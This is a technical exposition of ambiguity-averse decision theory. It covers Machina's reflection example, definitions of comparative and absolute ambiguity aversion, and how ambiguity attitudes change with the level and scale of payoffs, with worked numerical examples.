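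Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Cautious Dual-Self Expected Utility and Weak Uncertainty Aversion*, keep only a small part of Schmeidler's axiom, which is that a mixture of two equally good acts must be at least as good as either if it removes all the ambiguity. They illustrate the difference with an urn of red, green, blue and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet on "red or green" and a bet on "blue or black" hedge each other completely. But suppose one bet pays $105 for red and $95 for green, and another pays $95 for red and $105 for green. Mixing these leaves nearly all the ambiguity in place, so it is less clear why an ambiguity-averse person should want to mix them. Schmeidler's axiom applies to both mixtures, whereas the weaker axiom applies only to the first.

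For preferences whose functionals are translation invariant and positively homogeneous, Nakamura and Yanagita show that the weaker axiom leads to the rule

U(a) = the smaller of I(a) and J(a)

where I is the value of the game between the two selves when the hopeful self moves first. The conjugate J is the value when the same sets of priors are available but the cautious self chooses the set and the hopeful self chooses the prior. The person considers both games and adopts the worse result. If I is α-maxmin with α = 0.25 and priors from 0.4 to 0.6, then I values the bet on red at 55, J values it at 45, and U values it at 45.

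U satisfies the weaker axiom. Suppose that a and b are both worth v and that some mixture of them pays a sure k. Subtracting k from every payoff lowers all the values by k, so we can take k to be 0. If v were above 0, I(a) and J(a) would both be positive. Since J(a) = −I(−a), I(−a) would then be negative. I(b) would be negative too, because b is a positive multiple of −a when k = 0. This contradicts the assumption that b is worth v. Therefore v is at most 0, and the sure payoff is at least as good as either act.

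### Machina's reflection example

The functionals above show that quasiconcavity can fail, but not that a reasonable person would want to violate it. Mark Machina published two examples in 2009 that make this case, and one of them, the reflection example, needs only four acts. There are four states. The person knows that the first two together have a probability of one half, as do the last two, but knows nothing about how the probability divides within each pair. Suppose that $8,000 has a utility of 100, $4,000 has a utility of 60 and winning nothing has a utility of 0:

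| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 60 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| f₂ | 60 | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| f₃ | 0 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| f₄ | 0 | 60 | 100 | 60 |

Reversing the order of the states turns f₁ into f₄ and f₂ into f₃. The person's information is the same in either order, so f₁ should be as good as f₄, and f₂ as good as f₃. Siniscalchi (2008), in *Machina's Reflection Example and VEU Preferences*, describes the common preference for f₂ over f₁ and f₃ over f₄, which Machina conjectured and an experiment later found.

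No Choquet rule allows this pattern. The acts f₁ and f₂ both pay at least 60 in the same three states, and differ only in whether they pay the extra 40 in state 2 or state 3. Preferring f₂ therefore implies that state 3 has more weight than state 2. The same reasoning applied to f₃ and f₄ implies that state 2 has more weight than state 3.

Quasiconcavity also conflicts with the pattern if the person treats the two pairs of states as known even chances. Mixing f₂ and f₃ with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives (36, 76, 84, 24). Since f₂ and f₃ are equally good, quasiconcavity requires this mixture to be at least as good as f₂. Adding 24 in the first two states and subtracting 24 in the last two turns the mixture into f₁. This change has an expected value of zero under every prior that gives each pair a probability of one half. If all the relevant priors of a person with MBA preferences do so, that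 person is indifferent between the mixture and f₁. Hence f₁ must be at least as good as f₂, which is the opposite of the common choice.

The people who make this choice need not like ambiguity. Siniscalchi gives a functional that fits their choices and never values an act above its expected utility with equal probabilities for the four states. Let m be this expected utility, and let

V = m − ½v(d₁) − ½v(d₂), where v(t) = √(1 + |t|) − 1

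Here d₁ is a quarter of the difference between the payoffs in states 1 and 2, and d₂ is the same for states 3 and 4. For all four acts, m is 55. For f₁, the absolute values of d₁ and d₂ are 10 and 15, which gives a value of about 52.3. For f₂ they are 0 and 25, which gives about 53.0. The functional is normalised and monotone, but it is not quasiconcave, because v rises less and less steeply as the difference grows. Someone who follows it would rather have one large exposure to ambiguity than two smaller ones.

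A model can drop quasiconcavity and still fail to fit the pattern. Under α-maxmin with α above one half and a set of priors that respects the symmetries of the example, the person values each act at 55 minus a penalty proportional to the gap between its highest and lowest expected values. That gap is no larger for f₁ than for f₂, so f₁ is again at least as good. *Ambiguity Models and the Machina Paradoxes* (Baillon, L'Haridon and Placido, 2011) shows that Machina's two examples are a problem for maxmin, variational, α-maxmin and smooth preferences. Siniscalchi notes that the smooth rule conflicts with the reflection example when φ is concave. Chandrasekher and colleagues report that their game with cost functions can accommodate Machina's examples, because it includes Siniscalchi's functional as a special case.

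A defender of quasiconcavity could instead reject the assumption of expected utility over lotteries, which the argument used to treat f₁ and the mixture as equally good. Dillenberger and Segal (2015) do this by using a functional without expected utility on lotteries. They observe that an example by Baillon and colleagues that fits both of Machina's problems also lacks expected utility on lotteries.

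The remaining disagreement is about whether two small exposures to ambiguity are better than one large one. One reason to choose f₁ is that it seems diversified, since the unknown probabilities may be favourable in one pair of states and unfavourable in the other. A reason to prefer f₂ is that it involves only one thing the person knows nothing about.

*A Bayesian approach to the Machina paradox* (Joffily and van de Laar, 2025) offers another explanation, in which people have pessimistic prior beliefs about outcomes they have not observed. The model predicts stronger ambiguity aversion in the reflection example when the intermediate payoff is closer to the worst one. Under Siniscalchi's functional, the difference in value between f₂ and f₁ is the same whether the intermediate utility is 40 or 60. Varying the intermediate prize could therefore help distinguish the two explanations, if one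 measures the utility of each prize separately.

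## Comparing people and deciding who counts as ambiguity averse

Someone who follows Siniscalchi's functional for the reflection example is not ambiguity averse under Schmeidler's axiom. Other definitions do count that person as averse, because they are based on comparing certainty equivalents between people rather than on hedging.

### When one person is more averse than another

Ann is more ambiguity averse than Bob if, for every act f and every sure consequence x, Bob finds f at least as good as x whenever Ann does. (The definition includes the case in which they are equally averse.)

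The act f can itself be sure, so if Ann finds one lottery at least as good as another, Bob must too. Two people who maximise expected utility over lotteries can agree in this way only if their utility functions differ at most in scale, so we can give them the same u. Ann is then more averse than Bob exactly when

I_A(a) ≤ I_B(a), for every profile a

To prove this, let x be Ann's certainty equivalent for an act with profile a. She finds the act as good as x, so Bob finds it at least as good as x, and I_B(a) ≥ u(x) = I_A(a). Conversely, suppose Ann's values are never higher than Bob's. If she finds the act at least as good as a sure y, then I_B(a) ≥ I_A(a) ≥ u(y), so Bob also finds it at least as good as y.

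Ghirardato and Marinacci (1997) point out in *Ambiguity Made Precise* that the definition needs more care when acts pay money and there are no lotteries. Suppose two people think red and black equally likely, but the first has utility m for m dollars and the second has √m. A $100 bet on red is worth $50 to the first and $25 to the second, although neither reacts to ambiguity. Ghirardato and Marinacci therefore compare only people with the same utility function, which they establish from trade-offs within bets on a single event.

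The comparison leaves many pairs of people unranked. If Ann follows maxmin with probabilities of red from 0.4 to 0.6 and Bob with probabilities from 0.45 to 0.7, Ann values the bet on red less than Bob does (40 against 45) but the bet on black more (40 against 30). Two expected utility maximisers with different priors are never ranked. If the first person's values were never higher than the second's, the first person's probability for each state would be at most the second's, and since each prior adds up to one, the two priors would be the same.

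Among people who follow Choquet rules, Ann is more ambiguity averse than Bob exactly when she gives no event more weight than he does. Among people who follow maxmin, she is more averse exactly when her set of priors contains his. Two maxmin people can value every bet on an event equally and still differ in ambiguity aversion. Ghirardato and Marinacci give an example with three states, in which Bob's set contains (½, 0, ½), (0, 1, 0) and all their weighted averages. Ann's set also contains (½, ½, 0) and its weighted averages with Bob's priors. They agree on every bet on an event, but the profile (0, 50, 100) is worth 50 to Bob and only 25 to Ann.

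Among the preferences that are more averse than everyone in a group, the least averse one gives each act the lowest certainty equivalent that anyone in the group assigns to it, as Curello and Sinander (2020) show in *The preference lattice*. If the group consists of expected utility maximisers with the same u, one for each prior in C, this preference is maxmin with the set C.

### The comparison through G and through an index

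For quasiconcave functionals, Ann is more averse than Bob exactly when G_A(t, p) ≤ G_B(t, p) for every t and p, where G(t, p) is again the highest value among profiles with an expected payoff of at most t under p. If Ann values every profile no more than Bob does, then her highest value among these profiles is no greater than his. Conversely, I(a) is the minimum of G(Eₚ[a], p) over p, so if G_A ≤ G_B everywhere, then I_A(a) ≤ I_B(a) for every profile a.

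For variational rules on the whole real line, this means Ann's cost is at most Bob's for every prior. With the entropy penalty, reducing λ from 100 to 50 halves every cost and lowers the value of the bet on red from 38.0 to about 28.3. When K is bounded, several functions can replace G in the minimum, so the comparison has to use the functions given by the definition, not just any two that represent the preferences.

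Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues offer another measure, which does not require quasiconcavity. For any MBA preference, I(a) lies between the lowest and highest expected values of a over the relevant priors. The index α(a) gives its position in that range:

α(a) = (highest − I(a)) / (highest − lowest)

The index α(a) is 1 if the person values the profile at its lowest expected value and 0 if they value it at its highest. If the two are equal, α(a) does not affect the value, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues set it to one half. If Ann and Bob have the same u and the same relevant priors, Ann is more ambiguity averse than Bob exactly when her index is at least as high as his for every profile whose expected value varies over those priors.

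For example, with two states and positive payoffs, every prior is relevant both for Wald's rule and for I(x, y) = √(xy). Wald's rule always has an index of 1. Under the square-root rule, (4, 1) is worth 2, so its index is (4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or about 0.67. The payoff (100, 1) is worth 10 and has an index of about 0.91.

In the 120-ball urn, the relevant priors give red a probability of 1/4 and divide the rest among the other three colours in the proportions 5, 7 and 12, in any order. Averages of these priors are also relevant. A bet on green is worth 7/32 of the prize, and the probability of green ranges from 5/32 to 12/32, so the index is 5/7. A bet on "green or blue" is worth 12/32 of the prize, which matches the lowest probability of winning that bet, so the index is 1.

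The index α(a) can differ from the α in an α-maxmin formula. With two states, for instance, α-maxmin with α = 0.75 is equivalent to maxmin with a narrower set of priors. The relevant priors are the ones in that narrower set, so α(a) is 1.

### Aversion relative to an expected utility maximiser

To call someone averse to risk or ambiguity, and not just more averse than someone else, we need a neutral person to compare them with. In Menahem Yaari's theory of risk aversion, a person is risk averse if they are more risk averse than someone who maximises expected value. Ghirardato and Marinacci use expected utility as the benchmark for ambiguity, and define a person as ambiguity averse if they are more ambiguity averse than some expected utility maximiser.

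The functional of an expected utility maximiser with prior p is Eₚ. By the comparison above, the person is more averse than this maximiser exactly when

I(a) ≤ Eₚ[a], for every profile a

The priors that satisfy this condition form the core of I, so a person is averse by this definition exactly when the core is non-empty. A person is ambiguity seeking if some prior q satisfies I(a) ≥ E_q[a] for every a. If a person is both averse, with prior p, and seeking, with prior q, then E_q[a] ≤ I(a) ≤ Eₚ[a] for every a. This forces p = q, so only expected utility maximisers are neutral, meaning both averse and seeking.

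There are several ways to find the core:

- For maxmin, the core is C itself. Every prior in C gives an expected value at least as high as the minimum, and for any prior outside C, some profile has a lower expected value than it has under every prior in C.
- For a Choquet rule, the core consists of the priors with p(A) ≥ v(A) for every event A. The Choquet formula adds positive increments multiplied by event weights, so raising the weights to p raises the value.
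- For any I, a prior p is in the core exactly when G(t, p) = t for every t in K. If p is in the core, no profile that costs at most t is worth more than t, while a sure t is always affordable. Conversely, if G(t, p) = t for every t, then I(a) ≤ G(Eₚ[a], p) = Eₚ[a].
- If I is differentiable at a sure payoff k inside K, its partial derivatives there give the only possible member of the core. For a core prior p, the difference Eₚ[a] − I(a) is never negative and is zero at k. It therefore has a minimum at k, where its derivatives must be zero.

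For the square-root rule, G(t, p) is t/(2√(p(1 − p))), which equals t only at p = 0.5. The rule's core therefore contains only that prior, although every prior is relevant. In general, every core prior is relevant, because a prior outside the relevant set gives some profile a lower expected value than any relevant prior does, and so a value below I.

| Functional | Quasiconcave? | Core |
|---|---|---|
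| Maxmin, priors from 0.4 to 0.6 | Yes | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Variational, entropy cost, even reference prior | Yes | 0.5 only |
| Smooth, square root, equal weight on 0.4 and 0.6 | Yes | 0.5 only |
| Straight indifference lines | Yes | Empty |
| α-maxmin, three states, every prior, α = 0.75 | No | Priors giving each state at least 0.25 |
| The same with α = 0.6 | No | Empty |
| Choquet, 120-ball urn | No | 1/4 for red, 7/32 to 10/32 for each other colour |

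With α = 0.6, a bet on any one of the three states is worth 0.4 of the prize. A core prior would have to give each state at least 0.4, which is impossible.

### Hedging or a benchmark

The table shows that neither condition implies the other. The Choquet rule for the 120-ball urn has the uniform prior in its core, but it is not quasiconcave because it ranks a mixture of two equally good bets below either bet. The functional with straight indifference lines is quasiconcave, but its core is empty. A prior in the core would have to equal the functional's partial derivatives at every sure payoff k, and these derivatives, 0.4 + 0.2k and 0.6 − 0.2k, change with k.

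Two bets confirm this. The profile (1, 0) is worth 0.5, so any core prior must give the first state a probability of at least 0.5. The profile (0, 0.5) is worth 0.3/1.1, or about 0.273, so any core prior must also give the second state a probability of at least 0.545.

Ghirardato and Marinacci argue that Schmeidler's axiom produces ambiguity-averse behaviour but also imposes structure unrelated to ambiguity aversion. Their example is a Choquet rule for the three-colour urn that gives red a weight of 1/3, black and yellow 7/24 each, "black or yellow" 2/3, and the other two pairs 1/2 each. Someone who follows this rule makes Ellsberg's typical choices, preferring red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". But the capacity defined by these weights is not convex, because the weight of "red or black" is less than the sum of the weights of red and black.

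In that urn, their own definition matches Ellsberg's choices exactly, if ties are allowed. Suppose a Choquet rule gives red a weight of 1/3 and "black or yellow" a weight of 2/3, and treats black and yellow alike. If the core contains a prior, it also contains the same prior with black and yellow swapped, and the average of the two, which gives each colour 1/3. So black has a weight of at most 1/3 and "red or yellow" at most 2/3, which implies Ellsberg's choices or ties. Conversely, if those limits hold, the uniform prior is in the core.

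A defender of Schmeidler's axiom can object that the core definition counts some people who turn down hedges as ambiguity averse, such as the α-maxmin person with α = 0.75 who dislikes mixing bets on two of three states. The axiom is also more direct, since it concerns a person's own choices and needs no search for a benchmark. Ghirardato and Marinacci concede that their definition is demanding to check and hope someone will find a version that uses fewer of the person's choices.

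The two definitions agree about complete hedges, though Schmeidler's axiom requires liking partial hedges as well. Suppose several acts are each worth v and a mixture of them pays a sure k. Under a core prior, each act has an expected value of at least v, so the mixture does too, and k ≥ v. Chandrasekher and colleagues show that, when I is translation invariant and positively homogeneous, liking all complete hedges is equivalent to having a non-empty core. The equivalence fails without those properties of I. For example, the person with straight indifference lines never dislikes a hedge between equally good acts, but has an empty core.

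### Probabilistic sophistication as the benchmark

Some people violate expected utility even when they know the odds, as in Allais's problems. If we use expected utility as the benchmark for ambiguity neutrality, we can mistake these violations for a reaction to ambiguity. Epstein (1999), in *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion*, therefore uses a wider benchmark, the probabilistically sophisticated preferences of Machina and Schmeidler. Someone with such a preference assigns a probability to every event and ranks acts only by the probabilities of their outcomes, but need not maximise expected utility. The typical choices in Ellsberg's problems are inconsistent with any such preference, so Epstein treats these preferences as ambiguity neutral.

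A person might value a bet on either colour from the unknown urn at 25. If they also value a bet on the known even urn at 25, they may be treating every even chance as a 25 per cent chance, which Epstein's benchmark allows. If they value the known bet at 50, the difference must be due to ambiguity. The comparison with expected utility counts them as ambiguity averse in both cases.

To make this distinction, Epstein needs a list of unambiguous events. The comparison then uses all acts that depend only on these events, not just sure payoffs. A person is ambiguity averse if there is some probabilistically sophisticated preference such that the person weakly prefers an unambiguous act to another act whenever that preference does, and strictly prefers it whenever that preference does.

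Epstein objects to reading convexity of a capacity as aversion when acts do not involve lotteries. Take the three-colour urn again, with these weights:

| Event | Weight |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/12 |
| Black, or yellow | 1/6 each |
| "Black or yellow" | 1/3 |
| "Red or black", or "red or yellow" | 1/2 each |

The capacity is convex, yet the person prefers yellow to red and "red or black" to "black or yellow", the opposite of Ellsberg's typical choices. If red and "black or yellow" are the unambiguous events, no benchmark makes this person count as ambiguity averse. Since the person prefers "red or black" to the unambiguous "black or yellow", the benchmark must rank "red or black" as more likely, and therefore red as more likely than yellow. The person would then have to prefer the unambiguous bet on red to the bet on yellow, which contradicts their preference for yellow.

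Ghirardato and Marinacci reply that this person does not treat red as unambiguous, because the weights of red and "black or yellow" add up to only 5/12, so it is unclear why the choices should show a liking for ambiguity. By their definition the person is ambiguity averse, since the uniform prior is in the core.

They also object that Epstein's method gives strange results when few events count as unambiguous. Suppose one urn of 100 balls contains at least 40 red and 40 black, and another contains at least 10 of each. A person who follows a Choquet rule gives each colour a weight of 0.4 in the first urn and 0.1 in the second. If only sure payoffs count as unambiguous, the wider benchmark classifies this person as neutral.

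A longer list has to come from outside the person's choices. Someone may discount a weather forecast because they distrust the forecaster, or they may trust the forecast and still distort the probability. Ghirardato and Marinacci doubt that choices alone can separate these two cases. Epstein accepts that deriving the list from preferences would be better, but notes that Schmeidler also takes lotteries with known odds as given.

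In the Anscombe–Aumann setting, this dispute has little effect. Suppose a probabilistically sophisticated benchmark has prior m, ranks acts only by the overall chance of each prize, and ranks lotteries as the person does. It then ranks an act equally with the lottery that averages the act's consequences using the weights m(s). Since u is affine, that lottery has utility E_m[a], so the benchmark maximises expected utility. Epstein likewise suggests that a comparison with expected utility may be more relevant where people obey it for lotteries. The core definition is therefore a reasonable test in this setting, but when acts pay only money, it may also reflect distortions of known odds.

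### A benchmark for each act

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove a theorem that connects quasiconcavity with the core. If there is no worst consequence, an MBA preference satisfies Schmeidler's axiom exactly when, for each act f, there is an expected utility maximiser such that

if the maximiser finds f at least as good as g, then so does the person, for every act g

The maximiser's prior is a supporting prior of f, and by the duality theorem every act has one when I is quasiconcave. To prove the converse, let h be a mixture of two equally good acts f and g, and let p be the prior for h. The expected utility of h under p is an average of those of f and g, so it is at least as high as one of them. The person therefore finds h at least as good as that act, and hence as good as either, since f and g are equally good.

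Quasiconcavity is thus a kind of aversion relative to an expected-utility benchmark that may change from act to act. At a sure payoff k, it requires a prior p such that no act with an expected payoff of at most k is worth more than k. A prior is in the core exactly when it has this property at every k. The "if" direction follows from setting k = Eₚ[a].

The core definition requires one benchmark that works at every sure payoff, and other acts need not have one. Under Schmeidler's axiom, every act must have a benchmark, but these can all differ. For the functional with straight indifference lines, the benchmark at a sure k gives the first state a probability of 0.4 + 0.2k, so no two sure payoffs share a benchmark. In the 120-ball urn, the uniform prior works at every sure payoff, but the even mixture of the bets on green and blue has no benchmark, because under any prior at least one of the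 two bets has an expected payoff no higher than the mixture's, even though both bets are worth more than the mixture.

An unbounded payoff range does not guarantee a common benchmark. In a two-state example from Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, p is the probability of the first state, and G(t, p) is 2t/(1 + p) for t ≥ 0 and t/(1 + p) for t < 0. The profile (100, 50) has an expected payoff of 50(1 + p), so G is 100 for every p and the profile is worth 100. A core prior would therefore have to give the first state a probability of one. But the profile (−100, −50) is worth −50 by the same calculation, so the same prior would have to give the first state a probability of zero.

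Translation invariance rules this out. Let K be the whole real line and let p be the benchmark at a sure 0. If a has an expected payoff of at most k under p, subtracting k from every payoff gives a profile with an expected payoff of at most 0, which is worth at most 0. Adding k back shows that a is worth at most k. So p is a benchmark at every sure payoff and belongs to the core. For a variational rule on a bounded range, the shifted payoffs may fall outside the range, but any prior p with zero cost is in the core because I(a) ≤ Eₚ[a] + 0.

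### Classifying a given functional

These results give a procedure for classifying a formula:

1. Convert the formula to certainty equivalents and check that it is monotone.
2. Look for candidate benchmarks at the sure payoffs. Where I is differentiable, take its partial derivatives. If they differ between two sure payoffs, the person is neither averse nor seeking relative to expected utility. Where I has kinks, solve G(t, p) = t, or p(A) ≥ v(A) for a Choquet rule, and do the same for the conjugate J to test for seeking.
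3. For each candidate p, find the sign of Eₚ[a] − I(a) over all profiles. The person is averse if it is never negative for some candidate, seeking if it is never positive for some candidate, and neutral if it is always zero for some candidate. If every candidate gives both signs, the person is neither averse nor seeking.
4. Test quasiconcavity separately, and report both results. If I is concave, the core is certain to be non-empty. A concave function lies on or below some plane that touches it at a sure payoff, and normalisation and monotonicity make the plane's slopes a prior.
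5. If the data consist of money acts, check whether the person also departs from expected utility when the odds are known.

For example, let payoffs run from 0 to 100 and let

I(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + (x − y)³/100,000

This is normalised, and its partial derivatives are never below 0.2, so it is monotone. It assigns 60 to (100, 0) and 40 to (0, 100), as an expected utility maximiser with a probability of 0.6 for the first state would. But at every sure payoff both partial derivatives are 0.5, so the only candidate prior gives each state a probability of 0.5, and both bets then have an expected payoff of 50. The person values the first bet above 50 and the second below 50, so they are neither ambiguity averse nor ambiguity seeking.

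Quasiconcavity fails too. The person is indifferent between the profile (100, 0) and a sure 60, but values their even mixture, (80, 30), at only 56.25. The person does prefer some other mixtures to their components. For example, the person is indifferent between the profile (0, 100) and a sure 40, and values their even mixture, (20, 70), at 43.75.

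## Deciding whether ambiguity attitude may change with the level and scale of payoffs

For the maxmin person with priors from 0.4 to 0.6, adding 50 to both payoffs of the bet on red raises its value from 40 to 90, and doubling both payoffs raises it to 80. Other normalised, monotone and quasiconcave rules give different values. Choosing among them means deciding whether people mind ambiguity less when they are better off, or when the stakes are larger.

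### Shifts, multiples and their axioms

I is translation invariant if I(a + k) = I(a) + k whenever a + k stays within the payoff range. It is positively homogeneous if I(λa) = λI(a) for every λ > 0 that keeps λa within the range. Fabbri and colleagues also use one-sided versions:

- I is constant superadditive if I(a + k) ≥ I(a) + k for every k ≥ 0, and constant subadditive if the reverse inequality holds.
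- I is positively superhomogeneous if I(λa) ≥ λI(a) for every λ ≥ 1, and positively subhomogeneous if the reverse inequality holds.

Grant and Polak's axiom of constant absolute ambiguity aversion corresponds to translation invariance. For any act f, sure consequences x, y and z, and weight α strictly between 0 and 1, it requires that

if αf + (1 − α)x ≿ αz + (1 − α)x, then αf + (1 − α)y ≿ αz + (1 − α)y

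Decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion requires this only when y is at least as good as x. If x has utility 0 and z makes the first two mixtures equally good, then I(αa) = αu(z). Replacing x with a better y adds the sure amount (1 − α)u(y) to both sides, and the ambiguous side must remain at least as good. Its value therefore rises by at least that amount, as constant superadditivity requires.

The relative axioms concern mixtures of acts with the worst consequence, which has utility 0. Suppose a person finds an act at least as good as a sure payoff when each is mixed with the worst consequence in the same proportions. Under decreasing relative ambiguity aversion, this ranking still holds after any reduction in the share of the worst consequence. Reducing that share multiplies all the payoffs by a factor above 1, so the axiom corresponds to positive superhomogeneity.

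Unlike translation invariance, homogeneity depends on which consequence has utility 0. A rule that is homogeneous around two different sure payoffs, 0 and c, must also be translation invariant. Doubling the distance of a profile a from 0 gives 2a, and then halving the distance of 2a from c gives a + c/2. Because the rule is homogeneous around both payoffs, the profile's value changes in the same way, so adding c/2 to every payoff adds c/2 to the value.

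### What the usual rules allow

| Rule | Effect of adding a sure k > 0 | Effect of multiplying payoffs by λ > 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, maxmin, maxmax, α-maxmin, Choquet | Value rises by k | Value is λ times as high |
| Variational | Rises by k | At most λ times as high |
| Siniscalchi's functional for the reflection example | Rises by k | At least λ times as high |
| Confidence preferences | Rises by at least k | λ times as high |
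| Smooth, φ a logarithm or square root | Rises by at least k | λ times as high |
| Straight indifference lines | More than k for some profiles, less for others | More than λ times for some, less for others |

The last three rows assume payoffs that are never negative. Variational rules are subhomogeneous because they are concave and assign the value 0 to a sure payoff of 0. For example, with the entropy penalty and its parameter at 100, a person values bets on red that pay 50, 100 and 200 at 43.8, 38.0 and 28.3 per cent of the prize, so they become more cautious as the stakes grow.

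Under confidence preferences, caution depends on the level of payoffs instead. In the earlier example of these preferences, the bet on red is worth 44.4. Adding 50 to both payoffs raises its value to 100, the average payoff at even odds, so ambiguity no longer lowers the bet's value.

### Two consequences of translation invariance

If I is monotone and translation invariant, its value never changes by more than the largest change in any payoff. Let k be the largest amount by which a exceeds b in any state. Then a is at most as high as b + k in every state, so

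I(a) ≤ I(b + k) = I(b) + k

Swapping a and b bounds the change in the other direction. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) calls a functional a niveloid if it satisfies this inequality for every pair of profiles.

The proof adds a constant k to the profile b, so b + k must also lie in K. Akita and Nakamura state the result for a "tube", a set of profiles that contains every shift of its members by a constant. A bounded K is not a tube. For example, if payoffs run from 0 to 100, comparing (100, 0) with (0, 100) would require adding 100 to the second profile, which gives (100, 200) and exceeds the payoff range.

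The inequality still holds on a bounded interval K if I is continuous. If all payoffs lie strictly inside K, we can move from b to a in n equal steps. No payoff rises by more than k/n in a step, and for large n, adding k/n to any profile along the way keeps its payoffs inside K. The value therefore rises by at most k/n in each step and by at most k in total. Continuity extends the result to payoffs at the ends of K.

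If I is also quasiconcave, then it is concave. This follows from the earlier proof, in which a constant is added to one profile until both profiles have the same certainty equivalent.

Xia describes the same connection geometrically. A translation invariant functional is determined by the set of profiles to which it assigns a value of at least 0. The functional is concave exactly when this set is convex. It is concave and positively homogeneous exactly when the set is a convex cone, meaning a convex set that contains every positive multiple of its members.

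The proof of concavity shifts profiles, and the shifted payoffs must stay in K. When K is bounded, this is possible for two nearby profiles on the line from a to b whose payoffs all lie strictly inside K. By the earlier inequality, their values are close, so one can shift either profile to the value of the other without leaving K. The proof then shows that I is concave on every short stretch of the line. The slope of I therefore never increases along the line, so I is concave on the whole line. Continuity again extends the result to payoffs at the endpoints of K.

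To obtain a variational rule, *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* extends I from payoffs in K to all real payoffs. It values any profile a at the least upper bound of I(b) + k over all profiles b with payoffs in K and all amounts k for which b + k is nowhere above a. The inequality for niveloids ensures that the extension agrees with I on profiles with payoffs in K. The extension is monotone, normalised and translation invariant, and it is concave if I is. The dual function G(t, p) is then t + c(p), so I is variational.

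### A rule whose attitude changes with the level

The smooth rule with a logarithm shows how an attitude can change. Let the person put equal weight on two priors, which give an event probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. A bet that pays 2 if the event happens and 1 otherwise has expected payoffs of 1.75 and 1.25. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives

√(1.75 × 1.25) = √2.1875 ≈ 1.479

Adding 1 to both payoffs gives a bet that pays 3 or 2, which is worth √(2.75 × 2.25) ≈ 2.487. The value has risen by 1.008.

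One can express the change as a weight on the event, meaning the value the person places on each uncertain unit of payoff. The first bet pays 1 for certain and another 1 if the event happens, and its weight is 0.479. The weight is 0.487 in the second bet and 0.497 in a bet that pays 11 or 10. It approaches 0.5, the average of the two probabilities, as both payoffs rise by the same amount. Doubling the original payoffs to 4 and 2 doubles the value of the bet to 2.958 and leaves the weight at 0.479.

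Under the smooth rule, the ratio −φ″(t)/φ′(t) determines how ambiguity attitude responds to adding the same amount to every payoff, as it does for risk aversion. For the logarithm, this ratio is 1/t, which falls as t rises. The ratio −tφ″(t)/φ′(t) determines the response to multiplying every payoff by the same positive factor, and for the logarithm it is always 1. Fabbri and colleagues prove that, for payoffs of at least 1 and a concave φ, the smooth rule is positively superhomogeneous for every choice of weights on the priors exactly when this second ratio never rises with t. For φ(t) = t + √t, it strictly falls.

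### Choices over time

Someone who makes decisions over many periods may not be free to have attitudes of this kind. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* considers a person who faces a new ambiguous draw each period and values a plan by

V = u(now) + βI(value of the rest of the plan)

where β, between 0 and 1, discounts the future. The formula reflects three requirements that economists group under the name recursivity. Later choices do not overturn earlier plans (dynamic consistency), past consumption does not affect the ranking of what remains (history independence), and delaying everything by a period does not change a ranking (stationarity). Monotonicity here means that a plan with at least as much discounted lifetime utility in every state is at least as good.

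Together these requirements imply that I is translation invariant. To see the conflict with the logarithmic rule, let β be one half and compare two plans:

| | Utility now | Rest of the plan if the event happens | Rest of the plan otherwise | Lifetime utility in the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 or 2 |
| Plan B | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 or 2 |

Plans A and B have the same lifetime utility whether or not the event happens, so monotonicity requires indifference between them. But the recursive formula gives A a value of 1 + 0.5 × 2.487 ≈ 2.244 and B a value of 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.479 ≈ 2.240. The person would still choose A if its immediate utility were 0.003 lower, although A would then be worse than B in both cases.

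The general argument replaces these numbers with letters. Put utility c before a continuation with profile a + k, and put c + βk before a continuation with profile a. Both plans have lifetime utility c + βa + βk in every state, so

c + βI(a + k) = c + βk + βI(a)

and therefore I(a + k) = I(a) + k. If the range of immediate utility is too small for c and c + βk, one can add k in several smaller steps.

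The theorem also shows that a second functional, which evaluates the lifetime utility of the whole plan before anything happens, must be translation invariant too. If the person also likes hedging, both functionals are variational. The paper extends the result to people who learn from earlier draws. The first functional, I, may then depend on what they have observed, but it remains translation invariant after every history.

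The paper concludes that a modeller who wants both changing attitudes and the convenience of recursion should weaken monotonicity. The modeller could instead weaken history independence. In the example, the person has already enjoyed more under plan B when the draw comes, but looks only at the lower payoffs still ahead and so treats the bet more cautiously. Applying the logarithmic rule to lifetime utility would make A and B equally good. The person's attitude to later bets would then depend on past consumption, which the modeller would have to track.

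### Three models of changing attitudes

Xue (2012), in *Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion*, gives an example with an urn of 100 balls, of which 33 are red and 67 are black or yellow. A bet on a colour pays $100 if that colour is drawn, and the person also gets $t regardless. A risk-neutral person whose ambiguity attitude is translation invariant must have the same preference between red and black at every t. If their uncertainty aversion decreases as t rises, they may prefer red when t is small and black when t is large.

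Xue keeps quasiconcavity and describes such people in three equivalent ways:

- They take the lowest expected value over priors within some distance of a set of best guesses, and the distance shrinks as their assured utility rises.
- They average the lowest and highest expected values over a fixed set of priors, and the weight on the lowest falls as assured utility rises.
- They follow a variational rule in which the cost of a prior rises with the act's expected utility under that prior.

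In an example of the version with weights, the probability of black ranges from 0.27 to 0.40. With a weight of 0.75 on the lowest value, the black bet adds 0.75 × 27 + 0.25 × 40 = 30.25 to the assured amount, less than the 33 that the red bet adds. When the weight falls to 0.5, the black bet adds 33.5 and the person switches to it. Xue's theorem requires utility to be unbounded above and below, because it uses acts that are extremely good or bad in every state.

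Fabbri and colleagues drop both this requirement and quasiconcavity. Their rule for decreasing absolute aversion is

I(a) = max over c in C(a) of min over p of { Eₚ[a] + c(p) }

where the set C(a) of available cost functions depends on the act and never shrinks when payoffs rise. Adding k to every payoff adds k to every term and may make new cost functions available, so the value rises by at least k.

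One can construct C(a) from I by taking the costs c(p) = I(b) − Eₚ[b] for every profile b that is nowhere above a. If the functional is translation invariant, the hopeful self can use any b. Without translation invariance, allowing any b can make the value too high. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, using b = (3, 2) gives (2, 1) a value of 2.487 − 1 = 1.487, which is above its true value of 1.479.

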